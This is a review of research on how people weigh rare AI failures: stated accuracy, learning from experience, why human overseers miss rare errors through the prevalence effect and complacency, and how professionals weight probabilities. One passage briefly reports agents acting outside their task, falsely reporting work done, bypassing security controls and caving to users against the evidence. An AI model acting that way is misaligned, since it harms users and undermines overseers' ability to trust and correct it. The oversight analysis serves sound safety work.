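In *The effects of risk preferences on consumers' reference-dependent choices for autonomous vehicles*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's risk preferences in gambles predict their choices about autonomous vehicles. They ran the study in five Chinese cities where companies were testing these vehicles. They used a series of lottery choices to estimate three prospect theory parameters for each participant: probability weighting (using Prelec's formula), risk aversion and loss aversion. The participants then chose between an ordinary car, a private autonomous vehicle and a shared one in a range of hypothetical offers.

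People who were more tolerant of risk were more inclined to choose an autonomous vehicle. Participants also used the ordinary car as a reference point, and they were more sensitive to the autonomous vehicle's disadvantages, such as a higher price, than to its advantages, such as a shorter walk after the trip. These comparisons affected their choices more than the general loss aversion they had shown in the lotteries.

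On average, participants would pay an extra 28,880 yuan (about $4,000) for a private autonomous vehicle if the driver was no longer liable for crashes, and an extra 30,710 yuan for better data security. Both amounts concern the consequences of something going wrong rather than a stated reduction in its probability, so they can't be used to estimate how much weight people give to a small failure rate.

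Overweighting small probabilities doesn't necessarily make people reject a new technology. Liang and colleagues cite Liu's study of Chinese farmers deciding when to adopt genetically modified, pest-resistant cotton. Loss-averse farmers adopted it later, but those who gave more weight to small probabilities adopted it sooner, plausibly because the cotton protected them from a rare disaster. This weighting could likewise favor an AI that catches people's rare mistakes, but it would hurt one that makes rare mistakes of its own.

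### Advice from an AI with a stated accuracy

Most people who use an AI for advice form an opinion, see the AI's and decide whether to change their mind, rather than choosing between gambles. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) showed that a model's stated accuracy affected both how often people switched to its prediction and how much they said they trusted it. The effect depended on how accurate the model turned out to be when people used it.

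Later work suggests that the stated number has a less straightforward role. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy both affected trust considerably, while its confidence in individual predictions had little effect. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy Affect Human Reliance on the System*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain the accuracy rate of an AI that made loan predictions, but this didn't help people tell when to rely on the AI and when to rely on themselves.

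Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured in more detail how much people change their minds. Each of the 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI then classified the person as "more likely" over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a $6 bonus.

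About half the participants received no information about the AI's accuracy. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time, which was better than most people but worse than the best. In every round, they also saw that the AI correctly identified 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21.

Knowing the AI's accuracy made almost no difference to how much people revised their estimates, and it did not significantly improve their final estimates. Across both groups, participants' initial estimates pointed to the right age group 61.8% of the time and their revised estimates 66.2% of the time. They would have been right 76.3% of the time if they had copied the AI.

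The stated rates allow a comparison with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The AI says "over 21" for 83% of the people over 21 and wrongly for 30% of those under 21, so

new odds = old odds × 0.83 / 0.30

This assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's. The next table compares the formula's results with what participants did on average when the AI's answer was "over 21". The third column replaces 83% and 30% with their decision weights from Kamada and colleagues' curve.

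| First estimate | Bayes' rule | Bayes' rule with weighted rates | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 5% | 32% |
| About 45% | 69% | 64% | About 53% |

Participants who were unsure should have changed their estimate a lot but changed it only a little. Those who were almost certain that the person was under 21 should have barely changed theirs but shifted it by nearly 30 percentage points. Probability weighting explains only a small part of the first error and makes the second harder to explain. Perhaps people looked again when the advice flatly contradicted them but paid less attention to it when they were already unsure about a face.

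At the end, participants estimated how often the AI had been right. Those who had read that it was right 76% of the time gave an average of 68%, and those who had never seen that figure gave almost the same average, 67%. Both groups were reporting a belief about the AI, not making a choice, so they seem to have overestimated the failure rate, as Ana does, rather than overweighted it. A researcher could easily mistake the 68% for probability weighting, because Kamada and colleagues' curve also gives 76% a weight of 0.68.

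People who had received the information estimated the AI's accuracy slightly better, with an average error of 14 percentage points compared with 18 for the others. But this did not noticeably change how they used the AI's advice.

### Other reasons for rejecting an accurate AI

People may disregard a stated accuracy because they think they can do better themselves, an explanation He and colleagues suggested for their results. Someone who believes they judge ages correctly 80% of the time has a good reason to disregard an AI that is right 76% of the time. If they are actually right 62% of the time, as Kovach and colleagues' participants were on average, they are overestimating themselves rather than misjudging the AI. Either a lower failure rate or an accurate record of their own errors might persuade them to use it.

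Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) let people either choose between shapes themselves or delegate the choice. When participants departed from the strategy that would earn the most, they nearly always delegated too little. They didn't overestimate their own accuracy, so they seem to have valued making the choice themselves. They also delegated too little when they could lose money, which suggests that they weren't trying to pass on responsibility for painful decisions.

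This matters when researchers infer a decision weight from the price someone puts on an AI service. Suppose a shop owner believes the stated 1%, gives it a weight of exactly 0.01, and enjoys choosing suppliers herself. If she would give up $1 an order to keep doing so, she will turn down an agent that would save her 80 cents an order after accounting for losses from its failures. A researcher who ignored her enjoyment would conclude that she overweights the risk. But she would also turn down an agent that never failed if it saved her less than $1 an order.

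Concern about other people's opinions can also reduce reliance on an AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers could earn a contract extension based on feedback from an evaluator. They followed the AI's recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their work became worse. A lower failure rate may do little to increase reliance among workers who fear looking lazy or unskilled.

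Some people may doubt the stated failure rate, sometimes with good reason. A shop owner who reads that an agent fails in 1% of tasks may suspect that the developer tested it on easier orders than the shop places. If the owner therefore expects a 3% failure rate, they have the same reason as Ana to pay for the $3 check. Calling this overweighting would treat a sensible doubt about the test orders as a bias.

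Researchers could separate these explanations by also asking owners what failure rate they expect for their own orders, how often they make mistakes themselves, and how much they would pay for a check at failure rates of 1%, 0.1% and zero. The amount they would pay at zero would reveal any dislike of handing over the decision. Some owners could answer the same questions about a human assistant with the same failure rates, and some could answer in private. Overweighting would be the best explanation for owners who believe the stated rate, would pay nothing at zero, and would pay more than the expected loss at 1% whether a human or an AI does the work.

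## How using or supervising an AI changes the response to rare failures

A shop owner who has used an AI agent for a month has seen how often it fails in that shop, which the developer's published rate doesn't measure. People who learn about a risk from experience usually give a rare failure less weight than people who read its probability, and often less than the probability warrants. This is largely because most people who have used a reliable service only a few dozen times haven't seen it fail. People whose job is to catch an AI's failures tend to miss a larger share of them when failures are rare.

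### Reading the odds or sampling them

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel the same gambles in two forms. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen. Each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind the button, and these students could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

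In the gamble most like a rare AI failure, the students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, with each point worth 2 cents. Thirty-six percent of the students who read the odds took the risk, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes. Across all six gambles, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and in each one the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less to them than to the other group. Only 25 students in each group faced any given gamble, so these figures are rough.

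Later research found a smaller difference. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analyzed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The description-experience gap is the difference between the choices people make after reading the odds and those they make after sampling outcomes. It averaged 9.7 percentage points when measured by how often people chose as if the rare outcome mattered little, and 13.4 points when measured by how often prospect theory, with its 1992 parameters, predicted their choices.

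The gap was about 20 points when one option was a sure amount, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap nearly disappeared on the first measure. The owner who can pay $3 for a check or risk losing $200 has a sure option, so 20 points is probably the better estimate for that decision. The gap may be small or absent when an owner chooses between two agents that both fail occasionally.

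### How many users see a failure

Suppose many shop owners each place 20 orders through an agent that fails on 1% of orders. The chance that all 20 orders succeed is 0.99^20, so about 82% of the owners see no failure. About 17% see one, and about 2% see more than one.

If the owners go only by what they have seen, the 82% who saw no failures will pay nothing to have the agent's work checked. Owners who saw one failure in 20 orders will think the agent fails 5% of the time and pay up to $10 an order. The average is still $2, the true expected loss, but no owner would name that amount. In a survey, most of these owners would appear to neglect the risk, even if none of them is biased in weighting probabilities.

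This imbalance fades with use, as the table shows for the same 1% failure rate.

| Orders placed | Owners who see fewer failures than expected | As many as expected | More than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | | 18% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 13% | 42% |

People in experiments rarely sample enough to reach the lower rows. The median student in the 2004 study clicked 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the studies that Wulff and colleagues collected, people who could stop when they liked drew a median of 20 outcomes. In 36% of cases, at least one possible outcome never appeared in their draws.

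The students' choices depended heavily on the outcomes they happened to see. In the gamble with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the risk. Only six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected did so (46%), which is fairly close to the 36% among students who had read the odds. So people who learn from experience seem to be relaxed about a rare loss mainly when they have seen it less often than expected.

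### What remains when the sample is accurate

Small samples can't explain the whole gap. Researchers have tried to remove this cause by paying people more to keep sampling, requiring 100 draws, or arranging the draws to match the true odds. In such studies the gap still averaged about 15 points, with a range of 3.5 to 26. Wulff and colleagues also picked out cases in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true frequency. A gap remained in five of the six gambles that had enough of these cases.

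One possible cause is recency, the tendency for recent outcomes to count more than earlier ones. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into two halves. The average outcomes in the later half predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. Recency could make even an experienced user act like a beginner. An owner who has placed 1,000 orders but thinks only of the last 20 still has an 82% chance of remembering no failures.

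However, Wulff and colleagues found recency only when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. When the experimenter set the number of draws, earlier and later outcomes predicted choices about equally well. Fading memory is therefore a less likely explanation for recency. People may instead stop once an outcome decides them, as when an owner cancels a trial right after a wrong order. The last outcome then predicts the decision, even if the owner remembers all the others. A company that fixes the length of a trial might avoid this effect.

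Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that the two groups also differ in whether they know the probability. People who read "20%" know it, while people who see one success in five draws have to infer it. To separate this difference from the effect of experience, they had some participants read a record of a sample without drawing it themselves. These participants gave small probabilities less weight than people who read exact probabilities, but more than people who drew the same samples. So part of the gap comes from having only a sample, and part from seeing the outcomes one at a time.

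Still, not knowing the true failure rate doesn't justify ignoring failures. A few dozen orders without a failure can't rule out a rate above 1.5%, where a $3 check becomes worth buying.

It is also unclear whether people underweight the frequencies they have seen. Wulff and colleagues reviewed 32 analyses that estimated a weighting curve for decisions from experience. The estimates showed underweighting of rare outcomes in 12 analyses and overweighting in 14. The other six showed roughly accurate weighting, weaker overweighting than with stated odds, or no clear result. The methods varied too much for a simple count to settle the question. Experience does reliably change how people choose relative to the true odds, so the 1992 curve is a poor guide to how existing users of a service behave.

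### A stated rate combined with experience

Most users of AI services could have both a stated failure rate and their own experience. If the shop's orders resemble the developer's test cases, the owner should pool the two sets of results. Suppose the developer found 10 failures in 1,000 tasks. After 20 orders, the combined rate is 10/1,020, or 0.98%, if none failed, and 11/1,020, or 1.08%, if one did. The expected loss stays close to $2 an order in both cases, so the owner should hardly react to the first month's result.

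An owner should doubt a stated failure rate more when the failures they see would be less likely at that rate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of three or more failures in 20 orders is about one in 1,000. An owner who sees three has good reason to suspect that the developer tested the agent on easier orders.

People seem to rely on their own experience more than this calculation warrants. In *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice* (2008), Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer had people choose repeatedly between gambles with stated odds. Those who saw the result of each choice gave small probabilities less weight than those who didn't, although both groups saw the odds every time. A comparison of models suggested that feedback moved people's decision weights closer to the true probabilities. Regular use of a service may therefore reduce new customers' excessive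 worry about a published failure rate to about the right level.

Simply knowing that a failure is possible also helps. Klingebiel and Zhu cite studies in which people learned all the possible outcomes before sampling them. These people underweighted rare outcomes only a little, and some overweighted them. Even a vague notice that an AI can make mistakes may therefore stop an owner who has had 20 good orders from assuming that the agent never fails.

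### Failures that users of AI agents have seen

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how 73 experienced users react to agents' failures in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They used Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure, such as continuing to run without making progress, acting outside the task, or reporting work the agent hadn't done. Each participant read scenarios about five of these and said whether they had experienced each one. For each, they then rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate to an agent afterwards.

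Participants gave 365 ratings, 187 of them for failures they had experienced. On average, they rated these failures 0.6 points less serious than failures they had not experienced but considered plausible, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points higher. Mittal and colleagues compare this pattern to the description-experience gap.

The comparison is reasonable, but the ratings don't show that experience leads users to underweight failures. Participants saw no failure rates, and they rated how serious a failure was, not how much its probability influenced a choice. The gap in the gambling experiments also concerns rare outcomes, whereas many of these failures were common. Of the 17 people who rated an agent giving in to a user against the evidence, 15 had seen it happen.

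The direction of causation is also uncertain. The study recruited people who used agents often, so it may have missed those who stopped after an agent deleted important files. Those who remained may have had milder failures or less important tasks, or may have learned how to fix the damage. One participant threw away all of an agent's changes and redid the work, but rated the failure only "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again. A person who knows how to undo bad changes can reasonably worry less about them without misjudging how often they happen.

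Users also learn only from the failures they notice. Across the 23 kinds, participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (correlation −0.61). Suppose the shop owner notices only half of the agent's wrong orders. A 1% failure rate then looks like 0.5%, and about 90% of owners will believe that their first 20 orders all succeeded. If the unnoticed failures are also the most expensive, experience will understate the expected loss by even more than it understates the failure rate.

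### Bids after watching an AI fail

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by randomly assigning how many failures people saw. In the study, 577 U.S. adults watched an AI try to draw ten diagrams and saw it fail one, three or five times. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams. A participant whose bid at least matched a randomly drawn price paid that price, wrote a prompt and won $0.50 if the AI drew the right diagram.

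The table compares the average bids with three benchmarks. The first multiplies the prize by the success rate that participants saw. The second adjusts for the small sample with Bayes' rule, assuming that all success rates were equally likely beforehand. The third applies the 1992 weighting curve for gains to the observed rate and treats every cent as equally valuable.

| Failures in ten tasks | Expected prize | Allowing for the small sample | With the 1992 curve | Average bid |
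|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.42 | $0.36 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.33 | $0.27 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.21 | $0.21 |

More failures lowered bids only slightly. Between the top and bottom rows, the expected prize fell by 20 cents, while the average bid fell by 6 cents. The weighting curve predicts that bids would fall by about 15 cents, so it explains only part of why they fell so little. Participants who saw one failure bid 60% of the expected prize, compared with 84% for those who saw five.

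Winning also depended on the participant's own prompt, so the bids may have been low because people expected some of their prompts to fail. But that alone should have lowered all three bids by about the same proportion. Perhaps many participants weren't sure how the earlier tasks related to the new ones and chose a bid near the middle of the range.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because participants saw a summary of the AI's results, including its error rate, before they bid. The lowest error rate was 10%, and everyone saw at least one failure, so the results can't show how people respond to a 1% error rate when most of them never see a failure. The results do suggest that a developer who cuts the error rate from 50% to 10% shouldn't expect users' willingness to pay to rise in proportion.

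### The kind and timing of errors

Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. The average bids were $0.23 after easy-diagram mistakes and $0.25 after hard-diagram mistakes, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI seemed to bid less after seeing five errors if the errors were on easy tasks. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test.

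How much harm a failure could do probably matters more. Mittal and colleagues' participants rated bypassing security controls among the most serious failures, at 4.2 out of 5, and their willingness to delegate afterward was only 2.1. They rated the severity of needless requests for permission at 1.9. One security failure could therefore drive away more of an AI service's customers than many minor annoyances.

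Early failures may also have a lasting effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less. To avoid this effect in their own experiments, Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten cases. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks, about 10% of new users will see a failure within their first ten tasks. Those users may stay wary, or stop using the agent before they see how rarely it fails.

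### Algorithm aversion

The best-known research on people watching algorithms fail seems to contradict the description-experience gap. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, in one task about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

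How often the model was wrong largely explains the contradiction. Forecasts of a student's performance are nearly always at least slightly off, so everyone who watched the model saw errors. The gap for rare failures arises because most people see none. High expectations may have added to the disappointment, as they may have in Kim and Song's experiment.

Both processes could occur among customers of the same AI service. If shop owners each place 20 orders through an agent with a 1% failure rate, 82% of them will see no failures and may become more willing to rely on it, while the other 18% will see at least one and may become much less willing. A developer who looked only at average use might miss both changes.

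Algorithm aversion is not universal. Other researchers have found that people prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's, or follow automated advice too readily. Most of this work used simple tools that gave a number or a choice between two options. Anthis and colleagues think it is unclear how far such findings apply to generative AI, where a user often can't tell whether the tool or the prompt was at fault.

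### Why overseers miss rare failures

Someone supervising an AI has to find its failures rather than decide how much they matter, and rare failures are harder to find. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects on a screen, a task loosely modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

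If the same miss rates applied to the employee who checks the shop's orders, improving the agent would help less than expected. With an agent that fails on 10% of orders, the employee would miss 16 of the 100 wrong orders in every 1,000. With an agent that fails on 1%, the employee would miss 3 of 10. The second agent fails a tenth as often, but about a fifth as many wrong orders would get through. The check would also be worth less than it seemed, because an employee who catches 70% of mistakes saves an average of $1.40 an order, not $2.

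Some of these misses come from haste. When almost every image is empty, people get used to answering "nothing there" and may do so before they have finished looking. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer. But later work with more realistic baggage images found that many misses remained, so haste can't explain all of them.

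Missing more failures when they are rare can also be the right policy. Suppose the employee sees something slightly odd about an order and can take a second look, which costs $2 of working time. A missed failure costs $200. The second look is worthwhile if

(how typical the oddity is of wrong orders) / (how typical it is of correct orders) > (1 − p)/p × 2/200

where p is the failure rate. At p = 10%, the right-hand side is 0.09, so the employee should look again unless the order seems at least 11 times more typical of correct orders. At 1% it is 0.99, and at 0.1% it is about 10. An employee who wants only to minimize expected loss will therefore let more doubtful orders through as the agent improves. Missed failures alone don't show that an overseer is careless or underweights the risk.

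### Complacency with reliable automation

Overseers may also check a system too little because it usually works, which automation researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in 1993 with a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low.

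Participants had little trouble spotting the missed faults when watching the gauges was their only task. People with several things to do seem to turn their attention away from whatever has been reliable. This is sensible up to a point, since paying attention to a system that works leaves less for other tasks. But it means that an employee who supervises an AI agent while serving customers may do much worse than one tested on supervision alone.

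Complacency and the prevalence effect need different remedies. An overseer who looks at every order but overlooks the incorrect ones may need more time or a clearer display. A clearer display won't help an overseer who has stopped opening the orders.

### Telling overseers that the AI can be wrong

Vicente and Matute tested whether information about an AI's errors helps people catch them. Participants played clinicians who diagnosed a fictional disease from images of dark and light cells. The disease was present if a particular colour outnumbered the other, which most people could judge well on their own. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of the first 60 images, and participants then diagnosed another 25 without it.

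The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 images, all of the type in which one colour had a 60% majority. The first experiment compared people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, people who read that 80% were correct, and people who read neither. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often participants misdiagnosed the type of image that the AI got wrong.

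| Experiment | Information | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | None | About 30% | About 28% |
| 2 | General warning | About 17% | About 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

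In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read nothing, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the images with the AI on. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant at any point. This is weak support for the idea that reading an error rate makes people more careful than reading an accuracy rate.

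The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment but barely reduced them in the third while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned people did not differ significantly from that group. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so the third experiment provides only limited evidence for that conclusion.

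Having the AI had a much larger effect than any warning. People working alone misdiagnosed 4% of these images, while people with the AI misdiagnosed about a third. They could have outperformed the AI by ignoring it whenever it contradicted what they saw.

People followed the AI's mistakes even though they had a good idea of how often it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, fairly close to the true 17%. Those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. The group with the most accurate estimate also made the most errors, so people can know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still fail to recognize a particular mistake.

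Overseeing a reliable agent may be harder than it was in these experiments. The AI failed on a sixth of the images, and its mistakes followed a visible pattern. With a 1% failure rate and no pattern, an overseer would have far fewer chances to learn what a failure looks like. On the other hand, the participants were students and online workers with little at stake, and a clinician might check more carefully.

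### Approving an AI and supervising it

The same person can worry too much about a failure rate when approving an AI system and still miss the failures later. At approval, a manager reads "1%" and makes one decision from description. On the 1992 curve, the failure gets a weight of 0.040 instead of 0.01, so the manager may reject a useful system or pay too much for a safeguard. Once the system is running, the manager sees hundreds of correct results in a row and has to judge whether the next one is wrong, which it almost never is.

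Suppose the shop owner approves the agent on condition that an employee checks every order, at $3 per order. Over 1,000 orders, the checks cost $3,000. The owner expects them to prevent ten failures, or $2,000 of losses, and considers the extra $1,000 worth paying for safety. If the employee misses three of the ten, the checks prevent only $1,400 of losses. Overweighting the risk led the owner to pay for the checks, but it does not keep the employee alert.

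The owner could test the employee by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Adding 50 wrong orders to the 1,000 would raise the share of wrong orders from 1% to almost 6%, which should make the employee somewhat less likely to miss real ones. The owner could also measure the employee's catch rate instead of assuming that the employee catches everything. But the planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or the employee might learn to spot only the planted ones.

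## Whether professionals weight probabilities differently

A company may let someone who works with numbers or risk, such as a finance director, decide whether to adopt an AI system, and expect that person to treat a 1% failure rate as exactly 1%. Options traders come close to doing this when they price gambles with known odds. Accountants, executives and politicians mostly depart from expected utility in the same general way as students, though sometimes by less.

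Suppose Ben, who would pay $3 to have each of the agent's orders checked, asks his accountant Carla for advice, and she tells him to pay no more than $2. Her expertise could have changed the answer in four ways:

- She gives a known 1% chance a weight of 0.01.
- She holds a different belief about the probability. Perhaps she thinks the agent will fail on only 0.5% of this shop's orders, and would pay $2 to avoid an expected loss of $1.
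- She uses a different reference point. If the shop's budget already allows $2,000 a year for wrong orders, a single one may not feel like a loss to her.
- She multiplies 1% by $200 and goes by the result, even if the risk bothers her as much as it bothers Ben.

Carla is free of probability weighting only if she gives the 1% its proper weight without calculating. If she relies on calculation, she may still pay too much to insure her own phone when she doesn't calculate.

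### Known odds and uncertain events

Options traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on future prices, so they routinely price uncertain payoffs. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked professional traders to price gambles with known odds and bets on the future values of various stocks. The traders' prices for the gambles with known odds matched expected value. A trader who treated Ben's risk the same way would pay $2 for the check.

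In the bets on stocks, by contrast, an event changed the traders' prices more when it made an impossible payoff possible, or a possible payoff certain, than when it only made a payoff more likely. Prospect theory predicts this pattern, but Fox and colleagues attribute it to the traders' beliefs. People's probability judgments are often subadditive, meaning the probabilities they give to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give to the whole.

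For example, a trader might put the chance that a share ends the month below $40 at 30%, between $40 and $50 at 40%, and above $50 at 45%. These add up to 115%. If a bet on each range pays $100 when the share ends in that range, a trader who gives each probability its proper weight will value the three bets at $115 in total. The trader will therefore overpay, because together the bets always pay exactly $100.

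Even with a published failure rate, the chance that the agent will fail in Ben's shop is closer to the future price of a stock than to known odds, because someone has to judge how closely the shop's orders resemble the developer's test cases. If Carla estimates the chances of wrong items, wrong quantities and wrong addresses separately, she may put each at 0.5%, for a total of 1.5%, even if she would have put wrong orders as a whole at 1%. The expected loss then seems to be $3, and she recommends the check without overweighting the 1.5%.

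Expertise can also make beliefs more accurate. In *Information Cascades*, an experiment with more than 1,500 decisions, traders from the Chicago Board of Trade judged the quality of public information better than students did. The same skill might help a professional notice that a developer's test is weak evidence about their own business, although learning from other people's choices is quite different from reading a system card.

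We can't tell from the traders' prices for known gambles whether they sense how small 1% is or multiply the probability by the amount at stake, because both would produce a price of $2. The difference would matter if a trader had to decide in a meeting whether to approve an AI system. Nobody would ask for a price there, so the trader might not do the multiplication.

### The certainty effect in traders, accountants and politicians

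Haigh and List (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, compared Chicago traders with students on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that reveals the certainty effect. *The quantum foundations of utility and value*, which re-analyzes the experiment, lists the options:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | $7 for sure | 75% chance of $7, 20% chance of $10, 5% chance of nothing |
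| **Second choice** | 25% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $10 |

The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of $7 removed from both options, so expected utility theory implies that a person should choose the same letter both times. Option B is worth 25 cents more on average in each choice. Prospect theory, with its 1992 parameters, predicts that people will choose A first and then B.

Some traders and students chose as the paradox predicts, but the traders did so less often. However, according to *The quantum foundations of utility and value*, the two groups were consistent with each other in the simple choices and differed only in a third task that combined them. The traders may have been better at handling a complicated choice but no less sensitive to the 5% chance of nothing. The experiment tested the certainty effect and did not estimate a weighting curve, so it can't settle whether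 this explanation is right.

Accountants work with numbers, but their job doesn't involve pricing gambles. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) gave Allais problems to 648 students and 259 certified public accountants with an average of 11 years in practice. In the classic version, people first choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

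When one option was certain, 45% of the accountants and 46% of the students took it. When neither option was certain, only 15% of the accountants and 10% of the students took the safer one. Expected utility theory can't explain why almost four in ten people in both groups took the sure million when it was offered, but the riskier option when nothing was certain. Preferring the sure million is reasonable by itself, since a first million changes most people's lives more than the next four.

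Careless answers don't explain the switching well. If people had merely made mistakes equally often on both problems, about as many would have switched in each direction. Among the accountants, 92 switched as the paradox predicts and 18 switched the other way.

Reyna and colleagues also gave everyone three puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. The people who solved all three chose the gamble with the higher expected value more often than others, but they still showed the certainty effect. Of the accountants with perfect scores, 65% took the riskier option when the alternative was certain and 94% when it wasn't. Careful calculation seems to move choices towards expected value without removing the attraction of certainty. The millions at stake were hypothetical, though, so participants had no financial reason to calculate.

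Politicians may be somewhat less prone to probability weighting than other people. *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) tested Dutch members of parliament with standard gambles for real rewards and with hypothetical political decisions. The members departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, but slightly less than other people did. *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2022) adds a result on weighting itself: the members were less likely to overweight very small probabilities. *How politicians make decisions under risk* tested politicians on several related patterns, including the common ratio effect. These politicians also violated expected utility, but they made more rational choices than students did.

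These differences are hard to attribute to practice, since politicians rarely face gambles with stated odds and quick results. Politicians also differ from students in age and in having been selected by parties and voters. Vis and Stolwijk describe a meta-analysis by Kertzer in which political elites and the public usually responded alike to experimental treatments. When they differed, it was mostly because the elites were older, more educated and more often male.

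Fewer careless answers could also make professionals look less biased, because random answers can be mistaken for a preference, as they may have been in Oprea's experiments. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis, describes the same problem in measurements of risk aversion.

### Small chances of a large loss

Most of these experiments involve gains, but an AI failure usually causes a loss. List and Mason (2009), in *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?*, tested 29 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills and 101 students with real losses. The executives first earned at least $100 in other tasks. They then made 40 choices between gambles in which they could lose $80, $30 or nothing, and one choice, drawn at random, was played for real money. The students played for a tenth as much. The chance of the worst loss ranged from 1% to 20%.

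Expected utility fitted both groups poorly because their choices did not respond linearly to probabilities. List and Mason then estimated how much a typical person would pay to replace the $80 loss with a $30 one. The table's third column uses the 1992 loss curve, with every dollar valued equally.

| Fall in the chance of losing $80 | Expected saving | With the 1992 curve | Estimated payment |
|---|---|---|---|
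| 10% to 5% | $2.50 | $2.94 | $1.70 |
| 10% to zero | $5.00 | $8.51 | $3.53 |
| 5% to 2.5% | $1.25 | $1.97 | $1.35 |
| 5% to zero | $2.50 | $5.57 | $2.69 |

List and Mason give the expected saving in the last case as $5, but a 5% chance of losing an extra $50 is an expected loss of $2.50.

They conclude that a policy based on expected costs would considerably understate what people will pay to reduce such risks. These figures give that conclusion little support, because people would pay about 8% more than the expected saving when starting from a 5% chance, and roughly 30% less when starting from a 10% chance. The 1992 curve overpredicts every payment.

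The estimates are the same to the cent for executives and students, which is surprising because the groups faced different stakes and their choices differed significantly. They also show almost no extra payment for removing a risk completely. But List and Mason fitted a smooth formula to choices among gambles, and such a formula can easily miss a sharp change near zero probability. The experiment provides stronger evidence that executives depart from expected utility than it does about how much they would pay for an AI agent that never fails.

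### Framing and reference points

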